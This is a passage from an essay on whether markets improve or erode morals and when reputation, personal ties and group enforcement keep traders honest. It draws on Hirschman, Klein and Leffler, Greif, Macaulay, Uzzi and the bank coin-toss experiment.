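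So the argument that markets are efficient and the argument that they civilize people describe different kinds of markets, and economists chose the efficiency argument. *The Theory of Social Cooperation Historically and Robustly Contemplated* traces a similar narrowing in the argument about the "invisible hand", which at first concerned cooperation among strangers and later only efficiency. Hirschman thought the civilizing argument might be revived by newer economic work on limited information and lasting relationships between buyers and sellers.

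Hirschman also found the doux commerce thesis implied by a criticism of capitalism. Many critics, especially Marxists writing about Italy, Germany and Latin America, argued that capitalism had been too weak to sweep away the aristocracy and its values. Schumpeter had explained imperialism in this way during the First World War. He considered capitalism peaceful in itself and blamed war on a taste for heroics that was older than capitalism. Hirschman calls this the feudal-shackles thesis, and points out that it depends on the assumption that commerce would have civilized conduct if nothing had held it back.

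The political scientist Louis Hartz reached the opposite conclusion about the United States in 1955. Hartz thought the lack of a feudal past had harmed the country by leaving it without real conservatives or strong socialists. In his view, it therefore lacked the variety of ideas that protects liberty and was prone to a tyranny of the majority. If he was right, feudal remains can benefit a society. Hirschman arranges the four views by what dominates a society and whether the effect is good or bad.

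| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| The market dominates | Doux commerce: trade creates the morals that it needs | Self-destruction: trade wears those morals away |
| Older institutions keep their influence | Feudal blessings: the past leaves something valuable | Feudal shackles: the past holds commerce back |

Each view might be true of a particular country at a particular time, and Hirschman observes that writers usually had a particular country in mind. But he thinks combining the views is more adequate. The self-destruction and feudal-shackles views are the hardest to reconcile, because capitalism would have to be strong enough to destroy everything good in the old order but too weak to remove anything bad.

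Hirschman considers it "overwhelmingly likely" that the doux commerce and self-destruction theses are both true at once, and finds this no more contradictory than a firm having income and expenses. Regular trade creates trust and empathy, but it also spreads calculation into every part of life. The moral basis of a market society is therefore "constantly depleted and replenished at the same time". A crisis comes only if the losses exceed the gains, and anyone who predicts one has to name the circumstances that would cause it. Hirschman suspects that scholars resist this view because it keeps them from making confident predictions.

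Hirschman's view that trade can both build up trust and use it up is the most sensible position in the dispute, but it is incomplete. A theory that allows for both effects can explain any outcome after the event. It becomes testable only when someone specifies which kinds of trade build trust and which use it up, and Hirschman leaves most of that to others.

### The modern dispute

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey is the best-known recent defender of the thesis. A 2011 review of her book *The Bourgeois Virtues* (2006) in The Objective Standard quotes her as writing that capitalism "has not corrupted our souls" but has improved them. She argues that commercial life exercises seven traditional virtues: prudence, justice, courage, temperance, faith, hope and love. The Cato Institute quotes a passage in which she says prudence includes the good sense "to trade rather than to invade".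 She was more cautious in 1998, when she wrote that the growth of markets "promotes virtue, sometimes".

In *Do Markets Corrupt Our Morals?* (2019), Storr and Choi argue that the usual defences of markets concede too much, because calling the market a mere tool, or claiming that private greed produces public benefits, does not answer the charge that trade makes people worse. They try to answer that charge by comparing countries, and report that people in market societies give more to charity, trust strangers more and live with less corruption.

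Storr and Choi's comparison depends on how they sort the countries. To count as a market society, a country has to score well on whichever of five indices cover it. These indices measure such things as economic freedom and the rule of law. Sweden qualifies despite its large welfare state, while Spain does not. Countries with a strong rule of law will tend to have little corruption regardless of how trade affects character, so part of the result comes from the sorting. Storr and Choi call their evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

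Storr and Choi's best argument, a direct answer to the self-destruction thesis, is that traders learn from experience whom to trust, return to honest partners and avoid the rest. Markets therefore reward honesty every day, and no one has to rely on a fixed stock of inherited morals. They also ran a trading experiment to test whether adults can discover who is trustworthy and respond accordingly, and concluded that people in real markets may well be able to.

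Bergida (2020), in a review with the same title as the book, points out that this argument is limited because good behaviour might increase while virtue declines. The experiment is also evidence about reputation and selection rather than character, since people can find an honest partner without becoming honest themselves.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel makes two objections to markets in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), which Storr and Choi summarize. The first is that markets can be unfair, since desperate people may sell what they would otherwise keep. The second is that buying and selling certain goods corrupts them by making them worth less. For example, a prize for courage no longer honours its holder if anyone can buy it. Sandel adds that market incentives often drive out other motives, a claim that experimenters have since tested.

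The philosopher Debra Satz objects to particular markets, such as those in human organs, sex and blood diamonds. *Markets as Unintentionally Moral Wealth Creators*, a chapter of Storr and Choi's book, quotes her view that some markets stunt human capacities, some shape people's preferences for the worse, and some support "objectionably hierarchical relationships between people". National averages are not enough to answer this objection, because trade in bread and cloth might improve a country's morals overall while trade in kidneys harms the people who sell them. Storr and Choi accept that their conclusion leaves room for banning particular markets, so they and Satz need not disagree on this point.

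They disagree mainly with Sandel's broader claim that market values spread into parts of life where they do not belong. McCloskey shares some of his concern, and agrees in *The Moral Limits of Communitarianism* (2012) that the study of markets should be "remoralized". The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted in Law & Liberty's *Deirdre McCloskey Reviews Michael Sandel's What Money Can't Buy*, argues that Sandel looks at one good after another and so misses the effect of markets on a whole society's morals. Gintis says that movements for religious tolerance, gender equality and democracy have triumphed in market societies "and nowhere else".

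If Gintis is right, markets have not prevented moral progress on a large scale, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks they destroy morality in general. But he has not shown that markets caused the progress. Burke would credit the traditions that came before them, and the campaigners deserve some credit too. Markets are not enough to produce democracy, since Storr and Choi's own list of market societies includes Singapore, whose political system they describe as more autocratic.

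## When does self-interest alone keep a trader honest?

Even if markets use up inherited morals, fear of losing customers may keep traders honest. The economist Milton Friedman said on television in 1980 that the market itself protects consumers. Arbel (2024) quotes this remark alongside Adam Smith's on the dealer who makes twenty contracts a day. Fear of losing customers keeps only some traders honest, and a short calculation shows which ones.

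### What a cheat stands to lose

Suppose a trader makes one deal a year. An honest deal earns him h, and a dishonest one earns him a larger amount, g. He values next year's money less than this year's, so he multiplies it by a discount factor, δ, which is below 1. If he cheats, customers find out with probability p. If they do, nobody ever trades with him again.

Let h be $10, g be $50 and δ be 0.9. An honest trader earns $10 this year and $10 in every later year. To him the later years are worth $9, $8.10, $7.29 and so on, which adds up to $90. A cheat earns $50 this year but keeps the $90 only if he escapes discovery. So cheating gains him $40 for certain and puts $90 at risk. Honesty pays if 90p is at least 40, which means that customers must catch at least 44 percent of cheats. In general, honesty pays if

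δph/(1−δ) ≥ g − h

The left side is the future trade he can expect to lose, and the right side is what he gains by cheating now. A trader who plans to cheat every year faces the same threshold, because his choice is the same each time.

| Change to the example | Future trade that a caught cheat loses | Lowest chance of discovery that keeps him honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | 44% |
| He makes one deal a week | $4,930 | 0.8% |
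| He makes one deal every forty years | $0.15 | Even certainty is too little |
| Each year there is an even chance that he closes anyway | $8.18 | Even certainty is too little |
| An honest deal earns $4, and cheating still adds $40 | $36 | Even certainty is too little |
| Half his customers stay after they find out | $45 | 89% |

The trader who makes one deal a week is like Smith's merchant, and the one who makes a deal every forty years is like his ambassador. Self-interest keeps the merchant honest even if customers would catch him cheating less than 1% of the time, while the ambassador would lose almost nothing if caught.

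Trading often is not enough to keep a seller honest, though. A shop close to bankruptcy has little reason to protect its name, and neither does one with very thin margins. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of economic theory, lists four things that determine how well reputation works: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn, how much the seller values future trade, and how strongly buyers react to what they learn. The last is easy to overlook because simple models assume that every customer leaves a seller who cheats.

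### Starting again under a new name

Now suppose that a caught cheat can come back under a new name, at a cost of c, and carry on as before. Discovery costs him c instead of all his future trade. He pays it a year later, so honesty pays if

δpc ≥ g − h

With the same figures, a new name has to cost at least $44.40 even if customers catch every cheat. If they catch half, it has to cost $88.90. If a new name is free, no amount of detection will keep him honest. (Above $100, which is all the business is worth to him, a caught cheat would rather give up, and the earlier condition applies again.)

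Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem on the internet, where a new identity may take only a few keystrokes. One of their examples is a woman who told false stories of illness and abuse in an online support group and moved to another group each time the members found her out.

In their model, players meet at random each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. With permanent names they all cooperate, because they can punish anyone who cheated in the round before. When players can change names freely, newcomers have to cooperate while established players cheat them. These dues serve the same purpose as c, since a cheat who starts again under a new name owes them again. Honest newcomers owe them too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make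 mistakes, no other arrangement does much better. If a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, the dues reduce the gains from full cooperation by about 5 percent.

An entry fee would make the dues explicit, but a fee that deters rich cheats may keep poor people out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person one lifelong pseudonym per marketplace, using encryption to hide who uses which. Players could then distrust anyone who declined to use one. The system works only if the intermediary can tell who counts as one person, which is harder with AI systems that an owner can copy.

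The auction site eBay tried to create lasting reputations by letting buyers and sellers comment on each other. Friedman and Resnick cite two studies from 2000, by Lucking-Reiley and colleagues and by Bajari and Hortaçsu. Both found that negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some kinds of goods, but positive comments had no clear effect. If praise added little to prices, a seller with bad comments may not have lost much by registering again with a new email address, which was easy. New sellers may have had to accept lower prices for a while, and the size of that discount matters more for honesty than the size of the penalty for a bad comment.

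The comments were also more positive than the trades warranted. Buyers hesitated to complain, apparently because they feared a bad comment in return, and eBay's founder urged them to complain anyway. After one mishap, a buyer received a check for more than he had paid, with a request not to post a negative comment. Later customers never heard about the mishap, and hiding mishaps this way lowers p for every seller who can afford such a check. Cheap accounts inflate the comments further, because a seller can also use them to pose as his own satisfied customers.

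### Why honesty needs a profit margin

If honest trade earns nothing beyond its costs, a trader has no future profit to lose, and he cheats even if he is sure to be caught. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, built a theory of prices on this point. They assume that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. In their model, customers cannot judge quality before they buy, but if a firm cheats one of them, all the others know by the next time they shop. Even then, every firm cheats at the perfectly competitive price, because that price just covers the cost of good quality.

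Suppose a safe kettle costs $30 to make, and a flimsy one that looks identical costs $20. At a price of $30, an honest maker earns nothing and a cheat earns $10 on each kettle. If a maker sells the same number every year and δ is again 0.9, customers have to pay a premium of at least $1.11 per kettle to keep the maker honest, because $1.11 a year from next year onwards is worth $10 today. The premium has to be larger in Klein and Leffler's model, where a cheat would also make many more kettles before customers found out. They compare the premium to "protection money". Sensible customers pay the premium and avoid bargains, since a maker who sells safe kettles at $30 has no reason to keep making them safe. Klein and Leffler credit Smith with an early version of the idea, because he noticed that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workers because customers trust them with precious metals.

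The premium attracts new firms, but they cannot win customers by cutting prices, because customers distrust low prices. So they compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the extra profit and serves as collateral that the firm loses if it cheats. Advertising can work the same way even when it contains no information about the product, because it shows that the firm has spent money that only years of sales can repay.

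Competition therefore has mixed effects on honesty. It gives customers somewhere else to go, but it also reduces the profit margins that make a reputation worth keeping. Klein and Leffler started with the textbook market that Hirschman thought left no room for trust. When they kept its price but dropped the assumption that buyers have perfect knowledge, every seller in their model cheated. Other arrangements may serve customers better than a price premium. MacLeod's review of this literature finds that the efficiency of the mechanism depends heavily on what people are trading, and that better law or payment by results could often do more.

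### Last days and lasting names

A trader who knows which deal will be his last has no reason to be honest in it. Klein and Leffler show how this problem spreads to earlier deals. If customers know that a shop will close permanently in December, they won't pay for good quality that month. The shopkeeper then has no December profits to protect in November, so he cheats in November as well, and so on back to the shop's first day. The argument fails if customers know only that the shop will close some day, because future trade still has some value and the shopkeeper may stay honest to keep it.

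However, people retire at ages that others can guess. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, starts from the familiar result that the incentive to protect a reputation disappears as retirement approaches. But a firm's name can outlast its owner's career, and Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, showed how that might keep the owner honest until he retires.

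In Kreps's model, each owner runs the firm for a single period and earns 1 if he honours a customer's trust or 2 if he abuses it. He buys the firm's name at the start and can sell it for the same price when he leaves, but abusing a customer's trust makes the name worthless. An honest owner therefore gets his money back and ends up with 1, while a dishonest one ends up with 2 minus the price of the name. If the name costs more than 1, even an owner with no future in the business does better by being honest. A firm can then behave more honestly than the people in it would if they traded under their own names.

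The arrangement is fragile because the name has value only as long as customers expect its next owner to behave well, and he behaves well only because the name has value. If customers stop trusting the name, it loses its value, and the owner no longer has a reason to behave well. The model also requires the next buyer to hear about any abuse before he pays, but an owner who has cut corners for a year will try to sell before anyone notices.

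In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) finds that when customers cannot see that a firm has changed hands, names become valuable assets that people buy and sell, but there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy the good names. A careless baker may buy a careful baker's name and profit from its reputation for a while. Filipovich (2000) finds that, in several model economies, trade in names does not improve what customers get and can make it worse. So Kreps's result is best read as showing what a saleable name can do when customers and successors are well informed, which in many trades they are not.

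### Do honest sellers drive out dishonest ones?

Bar-Isaac and Tadelis's example of a chef helps separate selection from incentives. Customers can learn whether the chef has talent, but he cannot change it. He can choose between fresh ingredients and cheap ones, though, and fear of losing customers may affect that choice. In a selection account, honesty is like talent, which sellers either have or lack.

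In the earlier example, honest shops earn $10 a year and dishonest ones earn $50. If every $100 of profit pays for one new shop that behaves the same way under its own name, 100 honest shops become 110 after a year. Meanwhile, 100 dishonest shops open 50 more but lose any that customers catch. If customers catch 30, there are 120 left, and cheating is spreading faster than honesty. If they catch 50, there are 100 left, and honesty is gaining. The two groups grow equally if customers catch 40. If they catch fewer, competition spreads cheating, the opposite of what the doux commerce thesis requires, because dishonest shops have more money to expand.

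Self-interest does less to keep traders honest when buyers never learn what they bought, or learn too late. In a 1970 article about "lemons", or bad used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed that doubt about quality can stop trade that would benefit both sides. Suppose a sound car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a faulty one is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. A buyer who cannot tell them apart, and who thinks that half are sound, will pay at most $7,000. Owners of sound cars refuse that price, and soon only faulty cars are for sale. Telling the truth does not help the owner of a sound car, because the owner of a faulty one can make the same claim.

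An honest manufacturer is in a similar position if his costs are higher and buyers cannot see why. Competition then forces him to sell at a loss or close.

### Records that let strangers punish a cheat

Traders who will never meet again can still keep each other honest if each can find out how the other has behaved in the past. Merchants from one close community may already know this about each other, but strangers from distant towns usually don't. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modeled how such strangers could find out. Their model was inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne and by the "law merchant", a body of rules that merchants supposedly made themselves and used to judge their own disputes.

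In the model, two honest partners earn 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and no two traders ever meet twice. If nobody knows anything about a stranger's past, everyone cheats. Telling everyone about everything would cure this but cost too much. Milgrom and colleagues show that a single judge with a simple record is enough:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to ask whether the other owes any unpaid damages.
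2. If either does, or if either has failed to ask, they do not trade honestly.
3. After a deal, a trader who asked beforehand may complain, at his own expense, that the other cheated.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages to an honest victim.
5. The judge cannot force the cheat to pay, but he records the debt, and later partners will find it.

In the hardest worked case, cheating earns 7. The fee takes a third of the profit on an honest deal, so with δ at 0.9 a trader's future deals are worth 6. A complaint costs 3, and the victim receives only half the value of any payment. These incentives are only just strong enough. Paying damages costs the cheat 6, which equals both his extra gain from cheating and what he would lose by refusing to pay. The victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. If complaints cost a little more, victims would stop making them and the record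 would be empty.

This model doesn't require anyone to be public-spirited. A trader pays the judge's fee to ask about a partner's record because he can't complain later unless he has asked, and a partner could safely cheat someone who can't complain. The judge is the weak point, since he might demand a bribe to keep an honest merchant's record clean. Milgrom and colleagues reply that the judge may also have a reputation to protect because his business is valuable, but they examine only some of the ways he could abuse his position.

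In *The Medieval Law Merchant* (*Journal of Legal Analysis*, 2015), Kadens objects that medieval trade did not work like this. Fairs took place in or near towns that had laws and courts, and the lord who owned a fair appointed officers to inspect goods, collect tolls and provide justice. In Champagne in the early thirteenth century, merchants took their disputes to the secular or church authorities who had witnessed their contracts. The closest thing to the punishment in the model was that the wardens of the fairs banned merchants who broke contracts. But Kadens points out that the lord appointed these wardens, and that by the time they used bans regularly, in the 1260s and 1270s, the fairs had lost much of their importance for international trade in goods.

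Other historians agree with her. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) conclude that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Dyble (2025) writes in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* that archival research has found almost no evidence of a universal customary law among merchants.

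This removes the best-known historical example but doesn't affect the logic. Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge might be a local official, and a record of bad debts could restrain strangers no matter who kept it. Their model shows that shared records could keep strangers honest without force, but it is not evidence that medieval merchants managed without rulers.

Courts may even weaken traders' fear of losing business if they cheat. Masten and Prüfer (2013), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, find that courts and communities tend to support different kinds of deals, but that boycotts become less effective once courts are available. A merchant who can sue has less reason to turn away a known cheat, so the cheat loses less business when others find out. Some of the honesty that people credit to reputation in a modern economy may therefore come from courts.

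### The grocer who kept his customers

If the theory is right, Francis Newton, a London grocer, had every reason to be honest. He dealt repeatedly with the same people, gossip travelled quickly among them, and both a powerful guild and the courts could punish him. Yet he cheated on weights for nearly a decade, as Kadens (2019) describes in *Cheating Pays*. In 1622 the Court of Star Chamber fined him £1,000, an enormous sum, and ordered him to apologize in front of his guild. By then more than 100 people had testified in three lawsuits, so the whole trade knew what he had done. His old customers stayed with him anyway, merchants kept selling him expensive goods, and fathers kept sending him their sons as apprentices. He died a man of property in 1630.

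Kadens thinks the explanation is the size of the cheat. A customer notices if the sugar never arrives, but may not notice that it is an ounce short. If she does, she may assume it was a mistake, or decide that the missing sugar isn't worth a quarrel. So p is low for small cheats, and even when customers find out, they may not leave. In *The Dark Side of Reputation* (2019), Kadens adds that a good cover story can protect a cheater. A trader named Skynner, for example, stayed in business because people heard conflicting accounts of what he had done.

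Newton is one man, and his case is known in detail because the lawsuits left over 500 pages of records, so we cannot tell from it how common his kind of cheating was. But a dense network of customers, a guild and a court were not enough to ruin him. If Kadens is right about why, fear of losing trade deters large frauds best, and a trader can still earn a steady income from small ones.

Fear of losing business does not protect people outside the trade. A dyer who pollutes the river loses no customers, however visible the damage, unless the villagers downstream can persuade them to leave. The same fear can also sustain a harmful trade. A man who buys stolen goods from the same thieves every week has good reason to pay them in full. Self-interest alone can keep a trader honest where his partners can see cheating and he would lose a lot by leaving or starting again, but it gives him a reason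 to be honest only with those partners.

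## How much of business trust rests on personal and social ties?

Fear of losing business can keep strangers honest, but many traders know each other personally. They recommend their cousins, meet at weddings and remember who helped them in a bad year. If these ties keep them honest, trade may depend on trust that it did not create, much as Burke thought it depended on older manners. Pérez-Diaz (2006), in *Markets as conversations*, attributes more of this civility to trade itself, describing it as a kind of mostly wordless conversation that trains people in civil habits.

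### Wisconsin manufacturers and their contracts

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. He wanted to know when firms relied on contracts, meaning careful planning for whatever might go wrong, backed by the possibility of legal action.

The businesses Macaulay studied relied on contracts less than a lawyer might expect. Buyers and sellers agreed on the goods and the price, but often on little else. The conditions printed on the back of each side's forms often contradicted the other side's, and most purchasing agents seldom read them. One maker of packaging checked a sample of its orders from 1953 and found that three-quarters had no agreed terms or no binding contract. It took this risk even though it could not resell packaging that carried a customer's design. All ten purchasing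 agents Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be free to do so if they paid the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel, although the law also entitled the seller to his lost profit.

When something went wrong, the businesspeople Macaulay studied telephoned each other. One purchasing agent said that you don't read out contract clauses "if you ever want to do business again". None of the purchasing agents and sales managers whom he asked about lawsuits had ever been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

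Sellers had self-interested reasons to treat buyers well, since they wanted repeat orders and buyers gossiped about bad suppliers. Macaulay also found personal ties between firms. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years. The salesman brought news of shortages and price increases, bought dinners and gave Christmas presents. Their bosses might belong to the same country club. If a delivery was late, the salesman had to face an angry customer, so he put pressure on the production staff at his own firm.

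These friendships could also be unfair to rival sellers. A buyer's engineers who had received a lot of help from a seller's engineers might return the favour by writing specifications that only that seller could meet. The buyer's own firm may then have paid too much.

Macaulay warned that his sample might well be biased, and his evidence is mostly what managers said about themselves. Nor can we use it to separate the effect of friendship from that of hoping for future orders, because the same relationships usually involved both. He thought the business contract cases that most often reached the appeal courts were those in which a dealer sued a manufacturer for ending his franchise. Such a dealer had lost both the friendship and the future business, so his lawsuit does not show which had mattered more.

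Managers may not need a market to form such relationships. In *Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract*, Macaulay recalls that a Polish sociologist told him a study of managers in Polish industrial enterprises had found similar practices. Poland then had a planned economy. If the resemblance is real, people who depend on each other at work learn to accommodate each other even when competition puts little pressure on them to do so.

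### Why ties help both honest traders and frauds

*Economic Action and Social Structure* (Granovetter, 1985) is the best-known general account of personal and social ties in business. Granovetter argued that economic life is "embedded" in social relations, meaning that how people trade depends on whom they know and what has happened between them. He used this idea to explain why business is not full of fraud.

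Economists had offered two other explanations, but Granovetter thought neither was enough. One was that clever contracts and rules make cheating unprofitable. He replied that people with no other reason to be honest would keep inventing ways around the rules. The other was that most people have a general sense of morality. He accepted that this might explain why a traveller tips at a restaurant he will never visit again, but he doubted that it would keep people honest if they stood to lose a lot by it.

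Granovetter argued that people mainly trust those they have dealt with themselves, or those whom a trusted acquaintance has dealt with. Information from these dealings is detailed and easy to get, and a regular partner has a financial reason to behave well. He added that lasting business relations often create expectations of loyalty that go beyond money. In his example, strangers in a burning theatre may stampede because each expects the others to run, but family members escaping a burning house don't trample one another, because they count on each other.

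Granovetter was careful not to claim that personal ties guarantee honesty. An embezzler can reach the accounts only because colleagues trust him. Kickbacks and rigged bids usually need several people who trust each other to keep quiet. Builders who secretly agree on who will win a school contract may be honest with one another while they cheat the town.

### What close ties did for New York dressmakers

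The New York dress industry in the early 1990s was a hard test for Granovetter's idea. Hundreds of small contractors made garments for manufacturers, and a manufacturer who disliked one contractor could easily find another, so friendship should have mattered little. For *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, Uzzi (1996) spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms. The interviewees distinguished sharply between "market" relationships, in which only price mattered, and "close" or "special" ones.

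One chief executive gave an example of why he needed close ties. A manufacturer sends out fabric for 500 garments and gets 480 back. The contractor may have stolen the rest, but the trucker may have taken it, or the original shipment may have been short, and the manufacturer cannot find out which. A contractor who steals from several customers this way has, as the executive put it, "a nice little business on the side". The London grocer Francis Newton stayed prosperous through the same kind of small, deniable cheating.

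Most close relationships grew out of existing ties, and few began with a deal between strangers. One man who ran a cutting business agreed to cut garments for a manufacturer named Diana at 40 cents each, when the work was worth 80. He hardly knew her, and she offered no contract or collateral, but Norman, a friend of both, had asked him to help her. General reputation also mattered less than Uzzi expected, because firms came and went and people heard contradictory stories. One interviewee said that manufacturers could "play hit-and-run for years" before their reputation hurt them.

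So trust in this industry usually began with ties outside the deal, and trade then strengthened it. After an introduction, the two sides exchanged favours for a trial period, and if each returned them, they gradually stopped calculating. Uzzi's best evidence that this trust was more than prudence is a manufacturer who was moving all his production to Asia. He visited his close contractors and warned them nine months ahead, which was risky because they then had little to gain from careful work for him. One contractor confirmed that he had kept up his quality. Concern for reputation should no longer sustain cooperation so close to a last deal, yet both sides kept cooperating. This is only one case, though, and the contractor may have hoped for a good reference.

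Uzzi then used union records on 479 contractors, about a quarter of which failed in 1991, to see whether close ties helped firms survive. He measured how concentrated a contractor's business was by squaring the share of its work that went to each manufacturer and adding the squares. A contractor with one customer scores 1, and a contractor that divides its work equally among ten scores 0.1. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted failure rate was 27 percent for contractors with the most scattered business and 14 percent for those with the most concentrated.

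The benefit also depended on how the manufacturers that hired a contractor dealt with other contractors. Contractors did best when these manufacturers had a mixture of close and arm's-length relationships. They were more likely to fail when the manufacturers spread their work thinly or gave it only to a small circle. Uzzi argues that members of a closed circle stop hearing about new ideas and opportunities, and may spend more on helping friends than they can afford. Betrayal also does more damage among friends. One executive said that a close partner who felt cheated would "stay in business just long enough to get even". Uzzi (1997), in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, adds that relying too much on close ties leaves firms vulnerable to outside shocks.

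These figures are weaker evidence about trust than the interviews are, partly because they measure whether firms survived rather than whether they were honest. Concentrated business is also only a rough sign of friendship, and a large, steady customer might keep a shop open without any affection on either side. Uzzi allowed for each firm's age, size and number of customers, but his records covered too short a period to rule out that sound firms attract loyal customers.

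The records show roughly how much trade went through each kind of relationship. More than 80 percent of the links from manufacturers to contractors carried a tenth or less of the manufacturer's business, while about 45 percent of contractors did at least half of their work for a single manufacturer. Most relationships were therefore at arm's length, but many contractors probably had a closer relationship with the manufacturer they depended on.

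### The Maghribi traders

Personal acquaintance can keep only a few partners honest, but a larger group can police more of them if its members share news and punish cheats together. The most famous example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in old Cairo.

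A merchant in Egypt who sent pepper to Sicily needed an agent there to sell it, and he could not see what price the agent got. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members would all refuse to employ an agent who had cheated any one of them.

A merchant who joins a boycott on someone else's behalf may give up the best agent available. Greif argues that merchants join anyway because of what they expect other merchants to do. If each merchant believes that nobody else will hire a known cheat, the cheat has little future work to lose, so he is more likely to cheat again than an agent with a clean record. Each merchant therefore avoids him out of self-interest, which makes the belief true. If merchants instead expect only the victim to refuse to hire him, the cheat has as much to lose as any other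 agent, and the other merchants have no reason to avoid him.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, reports that about 15 percent of the content of the traders' letters concerned the conduct of other traders. He says that when Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Most Maghribi traders worked as both merchants and agents, so other traders often held money belonging to an accused agent. Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, a Tunisian agent, complained that people who owed him money withheld it after he was accused.

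The economic historians Edwards and Ogilvie, who had questioned private justice at the Champagne fairs, also dispute this account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011). They argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents, much as European merchants did. They accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally. But they say that this network had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work.

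Greif's reply goes through Edwards and Ogilvie's examples one by one. They had said, for instance, that Abūn's accusers spoke in a court of law, but Greif points out that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any hall where people gather. He also says that all the studies they cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and no actual dispute in a Muslim court. In his sample, only 2 percent of the agents were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims cooperated in much other business. He thinks the traders used courts to record agreements, settle some debts and make cheating public, but that courts did little to stop a distant agent from cheating.

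The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. After several unsuccessful appeals to a court, Yaḥyā's accuser appealed again and threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done unless the court settled the matter. Greif takes this as a sign that the court was weak, but the accuser still thought it worth appealing to, and he used the threat of bad publicity to get it to act.

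Greif has strong evidence that news travelled and did damage. His evidence on how often the whole group boycotted anyone is weaker, because he relies on five disputed examples. The small number of lawsuits is also hard to interpret. By Greif's count, only 26 of the 818 published documents on known traders are court documents, and most are letters. A collection made up mostly of letters will contain more gossip than litigation, whichever the traders relied on.

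Abūn's case also shows a drawback of this kind of punishment, which is that nobody can order merchants to trust a man again the way a court can reverse its verdict. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abūn cleared his name but still had little success in keeping or finding associates.

### Diamond dealers

The New York diamond trade had formal rules for this kind of group enforcement, which the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Dealers often sealed a valuable sale with only a handshake and a Yiddish phrase for luck and blessing. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take their disputes to arbitrators from the trade rather than to court. The arbitrators kept a judgment private as long as the loser paid, so he could still save his reputation. If he did not pay, the club publicized his default, and diamond exchanges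 in other countries heard about it too.

Many of the dealers were Orthodox Jews with relatives in the business. A cheat could lose his standing in his congregation as well as his customers, and could damage the prospects of the children who were to take over from him. Masten and Prüfer note that a voluntary community can punish a member only up to the value he places on staying in it. That value is very high for someone whose family, friends and religious life are in the same community as his trade, and it stays high at the end of his career, when he has no future sales to protect.

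Granovetter credits the diamond trade's honesty partly to dealers watching one another closely, but he also points to its well-publicized thefts by insiders. In 1982, the owner of a diamond company had an employee murdered for cooperating with investigators. The owner had been using invoices for fictitious sales to defraud a finance company, and he had needed his accounting staff's help to do it. The killer also shot the employee's assistant and three CBS technicians who tried to help.

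### Bankers and coins

Belonging to a group can also make people less honest, even when nobody in the group is watching. The economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), with 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. They knew beforehand which side would win, and each winning toss could earn them $20. The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but if everyone was honest, about half the reported tosses would be wins.

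Before the tosses, some employees, chosen at random, answered questions about their work at the bank, while the others answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television. Those asked about everyday matters reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, close to what honest people would report. Those asked about work reported winning 58.2 percent, which suggests that they reported roughly one losing toss in six as a win. Answering questions about their own work had no such effect on people in other industries.

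Employees were assigned their questions at random, and otherwise similar employees behaved differently depending on whether they had their work in mind. The result therefore does not simply mean that banks hire dishonest people. Cohn and his colleagues blamed the industry's culture. If they are right, an organization can change how honest a person is without changing the person's upbringing or offering any new reward for lying. But the employees may instead have been acting out the public image of bankers, in which case the result would be weaker evidence of how people in the bank treated one another.

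Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and reported in 2019 that reminding them of their work did not make them significantly more dishonest. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks willing to take part in such a study may be unusually honest. Cultures may also differ between banks or countries. Either way, the original result came from one bank and does not justify a verdict on bankers in general.

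### What ties add to a deal

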